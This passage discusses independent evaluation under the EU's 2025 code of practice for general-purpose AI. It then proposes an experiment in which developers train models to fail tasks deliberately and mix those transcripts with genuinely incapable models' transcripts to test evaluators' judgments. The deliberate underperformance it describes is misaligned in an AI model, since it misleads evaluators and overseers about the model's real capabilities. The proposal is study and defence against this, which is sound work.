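Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. New tests can reveal abilities that the developer missed. They do not replace a second reading of the developer's own transcripts, because two teams with different results may never discover that they would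 have interpreted the same result differently.

Developers could test these practices directly, because they can create transcripts with known answers. A company could train some models to fail tasks on purpose, mix their transcripts with those of models that fail because they lack the ability, and randomly assign evaluators to different procedures. Some would just give a reading, some would consider the opposite first, and others would expect to explain their reading to an unfamiliar reviewer. Each evaluator would state her confidence and predict her colleagues' answers. The company could then measure accuracy, overconfidence and misjudged agreement separately. However, models trained to fail on purpose may leave different traces from models that learned to do so on their own.
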